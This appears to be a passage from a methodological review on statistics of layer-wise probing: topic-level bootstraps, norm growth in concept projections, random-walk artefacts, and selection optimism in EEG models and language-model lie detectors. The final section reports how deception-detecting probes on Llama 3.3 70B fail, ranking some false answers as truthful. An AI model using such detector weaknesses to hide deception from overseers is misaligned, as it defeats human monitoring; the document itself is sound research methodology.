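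The test data could have been different, though. Chen and colleagues tested on ten topics, and the share of correct titles ranges from near 0% on some to over 90% on others. The test set has many tokens, but they come in groups that share a field or a topic, so they do not make up for the small number of topics. The topics are therefore the sample for a claim about this model's behaviour on computer science references. A bootstrap should resample whole topics from the ten, just as the one described for SEDD resamples whole reviews. Each resample gives a measure of the trend, such as the average AUROC over the later layers minus the average over the earlier ones.

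This procedure needs no estimate of f, because every redraw contains whole curves. A difference in averages is better than ρ here, because redrawing adds noise that reorders layers with nearly equal scores, which pulls ρ towards zero.

Ten topics are few for a bootstrap, so the intervals would tend to be too narrow. Five-fold cross-validation would test on all 50 topics. But a consistent trend can be convincing even with ten. If the score rose with depth in all ten, the probability of this by chance would be 1 in 1,024, assuming the topics are independent and the score in each is as likely to fall as to rise.

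Serial correlation also distorts Page's trend test, which ranks the layers within each topic and combines the rankings, because the test assumes that all orderings within a topic are equally likely when there is no trend. Calculating one trend per topic and then testing whether the average trend is above zero avoids this problem.

Other studies already use a similar unit. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) examines TabPFN-3, a model that makes predictions from tables, on 72 datasets. Probe accuracy rises by 4.73 percentage points from the start to the end of the network (95% interval 2.1 to 8.1). The paper describes this as an overall increase "despite local fluctuations", and comparing only the two ends cannot support a stronger claim.

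The layer comparisons in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) use 25 tasks as units. For LLaMA 3.1 8B, layer 27 scores below each of layers 29 and 31 on 24 of them. Layer 31 scores significantly higher than layer 29 (p = 0.024), but the difference (0.838 versus 0.836) is too small to matter for most purposes.

When testing a claim about language models in general, each model is one observation. *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry* (2026) calculates a separate Spearman trend over five layers for each vision model it studies. Such trends can be compared across models without assuming that layers are independent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their citation probes provide layer-wise curves for only one model. They repeated a different analysis on Mistral-Small-24B, testing each field's probe on the other fields. The fields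 were less clearly separated there than in Qwen, which is a reason not to assume that the layer-wise trends carry over.

A trend can be stable across test items and still be weak evidence about the concept. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) transfers a probe from one kind of text to another. The probe's AUROC is 0.98 at layer 28 and 0.53 at layer 22 (95% interval for the difference, 0.35 to 0.55). But any fixed direction has some AUROC at each layer, and many random directions scored as far from 0.5 as the probe did. Researchers therefore need to compare transferred probes with random directions as well as test them on new items. The comparison with random directions is less necessary for citation probes applied to their own field, because each was trained for that field at that layer.

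### Testing whether the five fields differ

Chen and colleagues conclude that the year trend differs significantly from all the others. They compare pairs of fields with Fisher's z-test, which again treats the 32 layers as independent. The test also treats the two curves as independent, although both come from references on the same topics.

A permutation test covers all five fields together. Its statistic is the variance of the five coefficients, which is 0.205. None of 10,000 shuffles of the field labels across all layer-score pairs gave a variance as large.

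The shuffling breaks up the curves. A shuffled "authors" curve may take its score at layer 20 from the venue field and its score at layer 22 from the title field. It jumps between about 0.8 and 0.93, so its correlation with depth is usually weak, and five such coefficients have a variance of only about 0.03. Real curves are much smoother. If all five true curves were flat, with unrelated noise and f = 0.8, each measured curve would still drift in its own direction, and the variance of the coefficients would average about 0.2. The tiny p-value could therefore come from the smoothness of the curves rather than from different trends.

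A permutation test can avoid this by exchanging whole curves. To compare year with authors, the researcher calculates the difference between their trends in each test topic. If the trends don't really differ, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. The researcher then tries all 1,024 ways of assigning signs to the ten differences and counts how many give an average at least as large as the observed one. The year trend may well pass such a test, since AUROC for year falls by 0.04 over the network, while AUROC for authors rises by about as much after its early low.

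### Peak intervals from added noise

Many papers name a peak layer without any measure of uncertainty. Chen and colleagues give a 95% bootstrap interval for each field:

| Field | Layer with the highest score | Median over resamples | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2 | 2 | 2 to 2 |
| Authors | 46 | 46 | 44 to 46 |
| DOI | 48 | 48 | 46 to 48 |
| Title | 64 | 64 | 62 to 64 |
| Venue | 4 | 36 | 4 to 48 |

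The paper describes the intervals for four of the five fields as non-overlapping, but those for authors and DOI both contain layer 46. The wide interval for venue is useful because it shows that the peak at layer 4 is unreliable.

It is unclear what the other intervals measure, because the only description, "10,000 resamples with Gaussian noise σ=0.001 to break ties", doesn't specify what was resampled. It can't have been the layers. When 32 layers are drawn with replacement, any given layer is missing from 36% of the resamples, so layer 2 could not have been the peak often enough to give an interval of 2 to 2.

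They may have kept the 32 scores fixed and added new noise each time, which would explain why they had to choose a noise level. In that case, the width of the intervals depends on the choice of σ = 0.001, and σ = 0.01 could give much wider intervals from the same scores. With σ = 0.001, a single other layer outscores the best one in at least 2.5% of resamples only if their original scores are within about 0.003 of each other. An interval of 2 to 2 would then mean that no other layer comes that close to layer 2 on this test set, though another layer could still score highest on other topics.

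The real noise in each AUROC is probably closer to 0.01 than to 0.001. About 14% of the model's references have correct authors, so ten average topics contain about 330 such references if the probes used all the prompts. With 330 correct and 330 incorrect references, all independent, a standard approximation puts the standard error of an AUROC of 0.935 at 0.010. Neighbouring layers share much of this noise, so it cancels in the difference between their scores. If the errors at layers 44 and 46 had a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.0045, compared with 0.0014 from the added noise. References on the same topic are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

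If Chen and colleagues redrew tokens or references before adding the noise, the intervals include some of this uncertainty but still treat related items as independent. A bootstrap over topics would record the best layer for each redrawn set of ten topics, measuring how often layer 46 remains the best for authors when the topics change. The percentiles of these best layers would not guarantee 95% coverage of the true peak, which requires a confidence set for the best layer.

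## Projections onto a concept direction: why they grow with depth

A projection depends on the length of the activation vector, so raw projections can rise steeply across layers even where the concept becomes no more prominent.

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, report such a curve and explain it correctly. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 28-layer language model, to prefer owls. Each of these "teachers" wrote number sequences, and a fresh copy of the original model was trained on them. That copy then wrote sequences for the next one, and so on for ten generations. To test whether the preference survived, they gave a trained model and the original model the same prompt and took the difference between their activation vectors. They then projected it onto the average difference between the teachers and the original model, scaled to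 length one.

The mean projection rises from 0.23 at layer 1 to 156.2 at layer 27, then falls to 108.4 at layer 28. Vo and colleagues describe this pattern as "mostly residual-norm growth rather than signal", so they do not read it as an owl preference that builds up through the network and peaks at layer 27. When they divide the projection by the average norm (vector length) at the same layer, they get 0.19 at layer 8, 0.33 at layer 14 and 0.42 at layers 16 and 24.

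They don't give this ratio for the last two layers, but they report the norms elsewhere as 410.8 at layer 27 and 285.2 at layer 28. Dividing the projections, 156.2 and 108.4, by these norms gives 0.38 for both layers. This removes the peak at layer 27, because the vectors at layer 28 are shorter and the projection shrinks in proportion. Relative to the norm, the signal rises until about layer 16 and is slightly lower at the end.

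### Fixed directions, new directions and units

Vo and colleagues computed a new direction at each layer, which shows how far apart two groups of activations are at that layer. A researcher can also take the direction from one layer and project the activations from all the other layers onto it. This measures only the part of the difference that lies along that direction, so it can miss a concept that is represented along a different direction in another layer.

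A projection can grow with depth even if the concept is equally strong at every layer. If the concept's direction turns a little from one layer to the next, with a cosine of 0.95 between neighbouring layers, and the turns are unrelated, then directions ten layers apart have a cosine of about 0.60. When vectors of constant length are projected onto the direction from layer 14, the projection peaks at layer 14 and falls to 60% of that value at layers 4 and 24. If the vectors also get 4.5% longer at each layer, the projection is 39% of its layer 14 value at layer 4 and 93% at layer 24, so the curve rises and then nearly levels off. Henry (2026) measures this turning directly in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, as the cosine between the directions at neighbouring layers.

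The unit used to measure a projection matters as much as the direction. In the table, h is an activation vector, v is a direction of length one, and a bar marks the average over a group of texts, A or B.

| Measure | Formula | If all activations double |
|---|---|---|
| Raw projection | v·h | Doubles |
| Raw gap between groups | v·(h̄_A − h̄_B) | Doubles |
| Cosine | v·h / ‖h‖ | Unchanged |
| Gap in standard deviations, d′ | v·(h̄_A − h̄_B) / s | Unchanged |
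| AUROC of the projections | Share of pairs in the right order | Unchanged |

Here s is the standard deviation of the projections within a group. If the projections are normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, the AUROC is Φ(d′/√2), so a gap of one standard deviation gives an AUROC of 0.76 and a gap of four gives 0.998. Larger gaps barely raise the AUROC but still raise d′. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses d′ rather than the AUROC for this reason. Across 36 datasets, it finds that d′ predicts how well adding the direction to a model's activations changes its behaviour.

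Growth with depth can remain after changing the unit and testing on new data. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) studies when a model refuses a request, using a new direction at each layer and measuring AUROC on held-out examples. The AUROC first exceeds 0.95 at layer 31 and lies between 0.996 and 0.998 across layers 50 to 55. By the formula above, d′ rises from about 2.3 to about 4, which longer vectors cannot explain.

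Other curves stop growing in the middle of the network once the researcher divides by the spread of the activations. *Truth is Universal* (2024) divides the variance between true and false statements by the variance within each group. In Mistral-7B, this ratio peaks at layer 13 of 32. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) finds that the same ratio peaks at different layers for different tasks. Henry divides the distance between two group averages by the spread within the groups, for seven concepts in 35 models, and often finds several peaks in one curve. Henry reports an average of 2.2 regions per concept and model but does not test their significance, and some of the weaker ones could be noise.

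These ratios use the spread over all dimensions, whereas d′ uses only the spread along v. Henry acknowledges that a few dimensions dominate the total spread, so two layers with the same ratio can differ in how well a good classifier would separate the groups.

Some studies of concept directions don't need to compare layers. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) compute a direction at each layer by subtracting a model's average activation when it plays other characters from its average activation as the usual assistant. They plot the projections by turn of conversation, normally at the middle layer, and find that models drift away from the assistant end in conversations about therapy or philosophy. Growth of the norm with depth can't produce this drift, because every point on the curve comes from the same layer.

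### How longer vectors raise the curve

The raw projection is the product of two factors,

v·h = ‖h‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the activation vector and the direction. If the angle stays the same, the projection grows exactly as fast as the norm. In GPT-2 XL, a language model with 48 layers, the norm grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41. This makes it 4.9 times as long over those 36 steps, and the same rate over 48 steps would give a factor of 8.3. A concept with a constant cosine would then have a smooth, eightfold rise in its projection.

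The norm can grow much faster in newer models. In the Qwen model that Vo and colleagues used, the teachers' projections rise from about 49 at layer 16 to about 164 at layer 24, while the average ratio of projection to norm is 0.42 at both layers. If the teachers' own ratio is also constant, the norm grows by about 16% per layer. The doses in the study's steering experiments imply that the norm is about 213 at layer 24 and nearly doubles over the next three layers. In some models, though, the norm shrinks over part of the network.

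*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) points out that some growth in the norm is expected because each layer adds a vector to the residual stream. But if those vectors have equal lengths and unrelated directions, the norm grows only with the square root of the number of layers. For the norm to grow steadily by 4.5% per layer, later layers must add longer vectors. A vector at right angles to the stream must be about 30% as long as the stream to produce that growth, while one pointing the same way needs to be only 4.5% as long. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) attributes exponential growth to gains that multiply from layer to layer.

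Norm growth can also hide a reversal in the cosine. If the norm grows by 4.5% per layer, the cosine can fall by 4.3% per layer without the projection falling. At those rates, the cosine roughly halves after 16 layers while the raw projection stays flat. If the norm grows by 16% per layer, the cosine can fall by nearly 14% per layer with the same result.

Dividing by the norm solves most of this. It is also justified because each layer in most current transformers first rescales the residual stream to a standard norm, so the stream's original norm hardly affects what the layer computes. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compared probes trained on the original vectors, on the same vectors scaled to norm one, and on the norms alone. The first two were about equally accurate, and the norm-only probes were close to chance. This was also true of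 Gemma models, whose norms vary much more than those of the Llama and Qwen models tested.

Dividing by the norm can be misleading, however. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) notes that a few entries of the activation vector can be large enough to dominate its norm while staying roughly constant across texts. If one such entry appears at layer 10 and is three times as large as the norm of the rest of the vector, the full norm increases by a factor of 3.2. The cosine with a concept direction that doesn't involve this entry then drops to about a third of its previous value, even though the concept can be read just as well. d′ avoids this problem because an entry that is the same for every text cancels from the gap and adds nothing to the standard deviation.

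### Running totals that look like trends

For a fixed direction, the projection at layer L is a sum over all the layers before it:

v·h_L = v·h_0 + v·a_1 + v·a_2 + … + v·a_L,

where h_0 is the vector that enters the first layer and a_l is what layer l adds. If the contributions v·a_l are unrelated to each other and as likely to be negative as positive, their running total is a random walk. Random walks often move far from where they began and stay there for a long time. With 32 contributions of similar size, about one walk in five stays on the same side of its starting point at every layer.

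Economists know this problem from long series of prices and output. Nelson and Kang (1983), in *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, fitted straight lines to random walks that had no tendency to rise or fall. The lines explained about 44% of the variance, however long the series was. For 32 independent values, a line is significant at the 5% level if it explains more than about 12%. The usual tests therefore find trends in random walks far too often. A standard correction for serial correlation, a problem that also affected the citation-error probes, helped only partly.

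Subtracting the fitted line creates a different false pattern. Nelson and Kang (1981) calculated in *Spurious Periodicity in Inappropriately Detrended Time Series* that the residuals of a random walk tend to oscillate with a period of about 0.83 times the length of the series. For 32 layers, that is about 27 layers, so the detrended curve has room for roughly one broad hump, which is easy to mistake for a peak layer.

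Using more texts won't remove this, because it isn't measurement noise. With enough texts, a higher total at layer 30 than at layer 5 does mean that the projection has increased, but the curve doesn't show that the layers have a common tendency to add the concept. If the same network were trained from another seed, its curve might go down.

Testing the layers' contributions instead of their sum addresses this. Suppose 32 layers contribute 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 between layers. The projection rises by 6.4, which may look large on a plot. But the standard error of the average contribution is 1/√32 = 0.18, so the average is only 1.1 standard errors above zero. A list of the contributions also shows whether the rise comes from many layers or from two or three.

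Three details complicate the test:

- The contributions get longer as the norm grows. If they grow by 4.5% per layer in a 48-layer network, the last twelve layers account for about two thirds of the variance of the total. Dividing each contribution by the norm of the stream at that layer gives the layers more equal weight.
- Real contributions are related to each other. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) compares 16 language models with a reference case in which the layers' additions are unrelated. The models' layers are more alike than those in the reference case, largely because their additions are correlated. Positive correlation makes long runs more common than in a random walk, and it makes the simple standard error above too small.
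- With a new direction at each layer, the projection is no longer an exact sum. Its change from one layer to the next is v_l·a_l + (v_l − v_{l−1})·h_{l−1}, and the second term comes only from the change of direction.

Accumulation affects curves with a new direction at each layer in another way. Every layer adds a vector to the difference between the two group averages. In thousands of dimensions, unrelated additions are nearly at right angles, so they rarely cancel and the difference vector gets longer at almost every step. Its length grows roughly with the square root of depth, by a factor of 2.8 from layer 4 to layer 32 if the layers' additions are equally long. The raw gap therefore rises smoothly and almost monotonically, even though no layer builds on what an earlier one did. If the rest of the activation vector accumulates in the same way, the ratio of the gap to the norm stays flat.

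### Directions that separate noise

A direction fitted to tell two groups of examples apart will separate those examples even if both groups come from the same distribution. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2013) illustrate this in *Direction-Projection-Permutation for High Dimensional Hypothesis Tests* with two samples of 50 points drawn from the same normal distribution in 1,000 dimensions. When they trained a linear classifier to distinguish the samples and projected the points onto its direction, the two groups looked clearly separated.

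For a direction fitted as a difference of means, the size of the effect follows from a short calculation. The direction is v = (h̄_A − h̄_B)/‖h̄_A − h̄_B‖, so the gap between the groups along v is

v·(h̄_A − h̄_B) = ‖h̄_A − h̄_B‖.

Sampling error makes the distance between two groups' sample averages positive even when their true averages are equal. If each of d dimensions has variance 1 and each group has n examples, the difference between the sample averages has variance 2/n in each dimension. The squared distance therefore averages 2d/n, and the gap along v is about √(2d/n). With d = 4,096 and n = 100, this is 9.1. The standard deviation along v within each group is about 1, so sampling error alone produces a gap of about nine standard deviations and an AUROC of almost exactly 1.

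*Significance Analysis of High-Dimensional, Low-Sample Size Partially Labeled Data* (2015) describes the same effect: when there are far more dimensions than examples, the distance between classes mostly reflects error summed over the dimensions. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) treats only one of the two groups as random, which makes the total variance of the direction tr(Σ)/N. Here Σ is that group's covariance matrix, tr sums its diagonal, and N is the number of examples. Doubling every activation multiplies tr(Σ) by four and doubles the noise gap. So if the spread of the activations grows by 4.5% per layer, the raw gap between two meaningless groups grows eightfold over 48 layers.

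Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which makes the gap smaller when one measures it in standard deviations. In the formula, d is then replaced by an effective number of dimensions,

k = (tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²),

which equals d if the variance is the same in all directions and is much smaller if a few directions dominate. The table gives the gap for groups with no true difference, followed by the AUROC on the same data.

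| Effective dimensions | 100 examples per group | 1,000 examples per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 (0.76) | 0.3 (0.59) |
| 200 | 2.0 (0.92) | 0.6 (0.67) |
| 4,096 | 9.1 (1.00) | 2.9 (0.98) |

If k rises from 50 to 200 between an early and a late layer, a curve based on 100 examples per group rises from 0.76 to 0.92 even when no concept is present. Measuring in standard deviations is therefore not enough when the same data are used to find the direction and compute the score.

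The bias can also hide real growth. Suppose that k = 4,096, n = 100 and the true gap grows from zero to three standard deviations. The measured gap then rises only from √82 ≈ 9.1 to √(82 + 9) ≈ 9.5, or about 5%.

On held-out examples, the gap averages zero if there is no true difference, because the sampling errors in the new examples are unrelated to the direction. With 100 new examples per group, the gap's standard error is about 0.14 standard deviations. *Question, Then Affirm* also uses held-out examples in a second analysis, where it estimates the average activation for three forms of a prompt from half of the scenes and projects the other half. Vo and colleagues built their directions from 20 prompts and measured the projections on 20 others. For each line of models, they also used only the teachers of the other two lines. Sampling error in the direction is therefore unlikely to explain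 their curve.

A held-out gap is a fair measure of the fitted direction, but it understates the distance between the groups. In the example with a true gap of three, the noisy direction has a cosine of about 0.3 with the true one, and the held-out gap is 0.9. With 1,000 training examples per group, it would be 2.2. Held-out gaps are comparable across layers only if the layers have the same number of training examples, and even then the gap falls further short in a layer with a higher k. To estimate the true distance, a researcher can split the data in half, compute the difference of means in each half, and take the inner product of the two difference vectors. On average, this inner product equals the square of the true distance, because the errors in the two halves are unrelated.

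### Control directions

A permutation test can check a fitted direction without setting data aside. The researcher shuffles the labels, fits a new direction to them, records the gap and repeats this many times. Refitting is necessary because a direction fitted to the real labels has already adapted to the noise in them. Wei and colleagues compared 50 points from a normal distribution with 50 from a distribution that had the same mean but a different spread. A test based on the raw gap correctly found no difference in means, but one based on a t-statistic, which divides the gap by its standard error, was sensitive to the difference in spread. The raw gap is therefore the better statistic for a permutation test within one layer, where norm growth is not an issue. Comparisons between layers still need a scaled measure.

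Many papers use random directions as controls, but these are easy to beat. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) explains that a random direction in d dimensions has an expected squared cosine of 1/d with any fixed direction. The paper finds that removing a concept's direction from the activations reduces the separation between the groups by 66.3% on average, about 2,550 times the median reduction for random directions. This ratio mainly reflects the width of the networks. With 4,096 dimensions, 66.3% is about 2,700 times 1/d, and the ratio would double in a network twice as wide if the concept were equally strong.

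Stricter controls can be built from the activations themselves. Vo and colleagues split a set of neutral activations in half and used the difference between the halves as a sham direction. At layer 16, the sham directions had an average absolute cosine of 0.108 with the direction being tested, compared with 0.013 for random directions. They also built a decoy direction from two sets of prompts about dolphins that differ in no relevant concept. The tenth-generation students had projections between 11.7 and 12.2 on the decoy, and between 11.8 and 14.3 on a direction that contrasts owls with dolphins. If random directions had been the only control, the owl-dolphin projections would have looked like evidence of an owl preference. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) also compares its scores with those from shuffled labels or invented concepts, and adds bootstrap intervals.

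Such controls still test only whether the direction is readable. Vo and colleagues found that the projection onto the teachers' direction was positive for every prompt at all 28 layers. But when they added that direction to the original model's activations at the same relative strength, the model mentioned owls in at most 2% of its answers when they added it at any of layers 1 to 20, and in 98% when they added it at layer 26. The height of a projection curve therefore does not reliably show where a concept affects the output.

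A claim about growth needs to be tested against control curves that span all the layers. A researcher could shuffle the labels 199 times, use each shuffle to build a sham direction at every layer, and calculate d′ on held-out texts. Each curve can then be summarized by one number, such as its average over the last third of the layers minus its average over the first third. If the real concept's number is higher than all 199 others, the p-value is 1/200. The sham curves come from the same layers as the real one, so they share its growing norms and accumulated additions, and the comparison doesn't require the layers to be independent.

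## EEG models and lie detectors: choosing the best layer

Researchers who name a best layer usually also report its score as a measure of what a probe can achieve. If they chose the layer by comparing test scores, that score is too high on average, because part of the top layer's lead is probably luck with the test items. The difference between the layer's measured score and its true score is called selection optimism.

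### How much the highest score exaggerates

Suppose 32 layers are equally good and their measured scores have independent, normally distributed errors with standard error SE. Each score is right on average, but the highest of the 32 is on average 2.07 SE too high. With a true accuracy of 0.775 and 1,000 test items, SE is 0.013, so the highest-scoring layer appears to reach about 0.80, and a plot of the scores would show a peak even though the layers are equally good.

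Correlation between layers reduces the excess. Noise that all layers share only shifts the whole curve, as in the test of SEDD, so it adds nothing to the excess on average. If every pair of layers has the same correlation r, the excess for 32 layers becomes

2.07 × SE × √(1 − r).

The table gives it in standard errors for networks of different depths.

| Equally good layers | r = 0 | r = 0.8 | r = 0.95 |
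|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 32 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 80 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

The number of layers affects the optimism much less than the correlation does. The shape of the true curve also matters, because a layer far below the top can't score highest by luck. On the first section's example curve, only the last few layers are close enough to do so. With 1,000 items and r = 0.8, the optimism for that curve is about 0.003, compared with 0.012 for 32 layers that all have an accuracy of 0.775.

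### Choosing a layer for EEG models

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) measured how much choosing the layer on test data affects the results. They studied six networks pretrained on large collections of EEG recordings, five public and one their own. They cut the recordings into five-second windows and fitted a logistic regression to the averaged activations at each of several stages of a network (twelve in their own model).

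Their comparison uses two sets of scores for each stage s, M_s^val on validation data and M_s^test on test data:

- The chosen stage ŝ is the one with the highest M_s^val.
- The reported score is R = M_ŝ^test.
- The gap between the chosen stage and the network's output stage is G = R − M_out^test.
- The selection penalty is π = max M_s^test − R, where the maximum is over all stages.

They calculated these for six models, each with pretrained and with random weights, on three benchmarks, for a total of 36 cells. The penalty, which is how much choosing the stage on test data would have raised the reported peak, averaged 0.034 and reached 0.191 in one cell.

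Choosing the stage on test data also biases the comparison with the output stage. The output is one of the candidates, so the best test score can never be below the output's. In nine cells, an intermediate stage chosen on test data appeared to beat the output, but the stage chosen on validation data scored more than 0.01 below it. In 11 cells, the stage chosen on validation data still beat the output by more than 0.01. For the five public models, the chosen stage averaged 0.034 above the output when chosen on test data and 0.003 below it when chosen on validation data.

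The 0.01 limit is not a significance test, and several of these gaps are small enough to be noise. On a benchmark with 1,152 test windows and accuracies near one third, the difference between two stages has a standard error of about 0.014 if their errors correlate at 0.5. The two reversals on that benchmark have a gap of −0.016, so there may be no real difference. Two of the surviving gaps, 0.011 and 0.015, are even less certain because they come from a benchmark with only 159 test windows.

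### Small test sets and different people

The penalties differ greatly between the benchmarks. The task in APAVA is to detect whether a person has Alzheimer's disease, and the task in the other two is to identify which movement a person is imagining. The table's last column gives the penalty that noise alone would produce, assuming twelve equally good stages, a correlation of 0.5 and independent windows.

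| Benchmark | Test windows | People in the test set | Average penalty | From noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APAVA | 159 | Four | 0.075 | 0.03 |
| BCI IV 2a | 1,152 | Two, neither in the validation data | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Lee2019 | 2,600 | The same people as in the validation data | 0.011 | 0.013 |

Noise is enough to explain the penalty on the two larger benchmarks, which averages 0.013, but it explains less than half of the penalty on APAVA. One reason is probably that windows from the same person resemble each other. If the 159 windows contained only as much information as about 30 independent ones, which is plausible for four people, noise alone would explain the whole penalty.

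Another possible reason is that the best stage for the people in the validation data is not the best for the four people in the test data. The penalty includes this effect, because it grows whenever validation picks a poor stage. The effect can be large. On APAVA, validation picked an early stage of the public model LuMamba that has an AUROC of about 0.836. The model's output stage scores about 0.975, and the best stage on the test data is only 0.006 higher than that.

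Jeon and colleagues count this cell among those where the apparent advantage of an intermediate stage was an artefact of selecting the stage on test data. That is fair, since an advantage of 0.006 on 159 windows is meaningless. But the validated gap of −0.139 mainly reflects a poor choice of stage during validation, so it is not evidence that intermediate stages in general are that much worse than the output.

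Near-ties in the validation scores cause a related problem. Jeon and colleagues compared pretrained and untrained versions of LUNA, another public model, on APAVA in two separate runs. The advantage of pretraining was 0.011 in one run and 0.104 in the other, because several stages had nearly equal validation scores and a different one was chosen each time. Choosing the layer on validation data removes the upward bias, but with so few windows the choice can be almost arbitrary.

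### The same network without training

Even a peak that holds up in validation may not reflect anything the network learned. A network with random weights still filters and mixes its input, and a probe can use whatever information remains. Jeon and colleagues therefore probed a version of each model with the same architecture but random weights.

The largest surviving gap is in the paper's own model on Lee2019, where an early stage reaches an AUROC of 0.708 and the output only 0.506, a gap of 0.202. The untrained version of the model has a gap of 0.183 and a peak of about 0.70. The signal is therefore readable early in the network and lost later, whether or not the network has been trained. The small difference between the two peaks is not evidence of learning, because two random draws of the same untrained network differed by 0.030 on average.

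A scaling error in the model's first layer helps to explain the pattern. The layer should have passed frequencies from 2 to 100 Hz, but it passed almost nothing above 1 Hz, and the standard signals of imagined movement lie between 8 and 30 Hz. A much simpler classifier that uses only signal strength in five frequency bands scored between 0.733 and 0.743 on the same data, higher than the network's peak.

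Jeon and colleagues also used probe scores on Lee2019 to decide which versions of their architecture to keep. This is another form of selection, and choosing the stage on validation data doesn't undo it. They acknowledge this and mark the affected results.

Five of the 11 surviving gaps come from untrained networks. Among the pretrained ones, the best candidate for a learned peak is the public model CBraMod on APAVA, with a gap of 0.110 against 0.011 in its twin. The best score there was also the same on validation and test data, but the result is based on four people.

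The untrained twin also helps judge how high a peak is. EEGPT, also a public model, has a surviving gap of 0.073 on APAVA, but its chosen stage scores only 0.64, while its untrained twin reaches about 0.9. A researcher who saw only the pretrained curve might conclude that the middle of the network represents the disease well, even though random weights would have worked much better.

### Where selection made little difference

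Studies of language models have found smaller effects. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) trained probes to read properties of words, such as their last letter, from 16 models. They used 800 examples per task and 12 layers, and split the examples into three folds with no word in more than one. For each test fold, they chose the layer by its accuracy on the other two folds. Taking the highest accuracy over all layers instead gave results 0.001 to 0.019 higher, depending on the task.

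This is about what the formula predicts. At an accuracy of 0.8, 800 examples give a standard error of 0.014. For 12 equally good layers, the excess would be 0.023 with independent errors and 0.010 with errors correlated at 0.8. As Acharya and colleagues point out, the check is imperfect because the accuracies used to choose the layer for one test fold came from probes trained partly on that fold. The test words could therefore still have influenced the choice.

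Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, trained probes to distinguish factual from hallucinated (made-up) answers on three models and three datasets. They repeated their evaluation with nested cross-validation, which keeps each test fold out of the choice of layer. The results differed from those of ordinary cross-validation by at most 0.010.

The lie-detector datasets contain between 4,135 and 20,000 examples. With 4,135 examples, half of them factual, an AUROC of 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.0035, roughly an eighth of the standard error of a typical APAVA score. The curves are also smooth near their peaks. For one Qwen model, the five highest-scoring layers are adjacent and all score above 0.93, with a maximum of 0.943. Picking the wrong one of these five lowers the score by at most about 0.01, whereas picking the wrong stage of LuMamba lowered it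 by 0.14.

The studies therefore agree better than you would expect from their headline numbers. Without APAVA, the average penalty for the EEG models is 0.013, within the range that Acharya and colleagues found. Lee and colleagues call a difference of 0.010 negligible, and it hardly matters for a probe that scores 0.95 where chance is 0.5. But it does matter for their claim that averaging the probes of five layers improves on the best single layer, because that gain is only 0.002. That claim needs the stricter procedure.

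### Lie detectors: when the validation data are the problem

In all these cases the validation data came from the same task as the test data. This is often not true for lie detectors, which are probes meant to tell from a language model's activations whether its answer is truthful. Researchers normally train them on simple artificial examples and apply them to other situations.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, rebuilt probes from earlier work on Llama 3.3 70B, a language model with 80 layers. For each probe they held back part of its own training data for validation and took the earliest layer with the highest validation AUROC. For most probes this gave a layer between 18 and 34. For two it gave layers 4 and 5.

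The training data for these two probes helps explain why their chosen layers are early. The probe that von Klinski and colleagues call RepE learns from factual statements that follow an instruction to be either honest or dishonest. A probe can do well on this data just by detecting the instruction, which is probably easy in many layers. The other probe, SD (for "self-description"), learns from only two examples, the answers "Yes" and "No" to the question "Are you being deceptive?", which almost any layer can separate. When several layers tie for the highest score, the rule picks the earliest.

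For their main results, von Klinski and colleagues instead chose the layers that did best on a separate dataset of deceptive role-play: layer 22 for RepE and layer 36 for SD. They also report scores at the early layers, so readers can compare the two choices of layer on five test sets.

In two of these sets, the model plays characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. In the "own prompt" version, each answer follows the prompt that produced it, so only the false answers follow a character prompt. In the "shared prompt" version, both true and false answers follow the character prompt. Each of the other three sets gives the false answers a property that a probe might mistake for truth. In one, the false answer is the more likely one. In another, it matches what a character privately believes. In the third, it satisfies a formatting instruction that the true answer breaks.

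| Probe and layer | Own prompt | Shared prompt | False answer more likely | False answer matches belief | False answer obeys instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepE, layer 4 | 0.645 | 0.472 | 0.493 | 0.551 | 0.520 |
| RepE, layer 22 | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| SD, layer 5 | 0.470 | 0.474 | 0.409 | 0.292 | 0.505 |
| SD, layer 36 | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |

For RepE, layer 22 scores higher than layer 4 on two sets and lower on three, so later layers are not consistently better. Layer 22's score of 0.170 comes from a set of 400 answers, where an uninformative probe would have a standard error of about 0.03, so it is 11 standard errors below chance. The probe separates these answers well but ranks most of the false ones as more truthful than the true ones, probably because the false answers obey the instruction. Layer 4 is close to chance on most sets.

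A larger validation set would not help here. Let μ_s^A be the true score of layer s on the validation task and μ_s^B its true score on the task of interest. With unlimited validation data, the researcher would find the layer ŝ with the highest μ_s^A. But the loss on the task of interest,

max μ_s^B − μ_ŝ^B,

would remain, because it depends on how the two tasks differ and not on the number of items. Noise in the selection shrinks as the validation set grows, whereas a mismatch between tasks does not.

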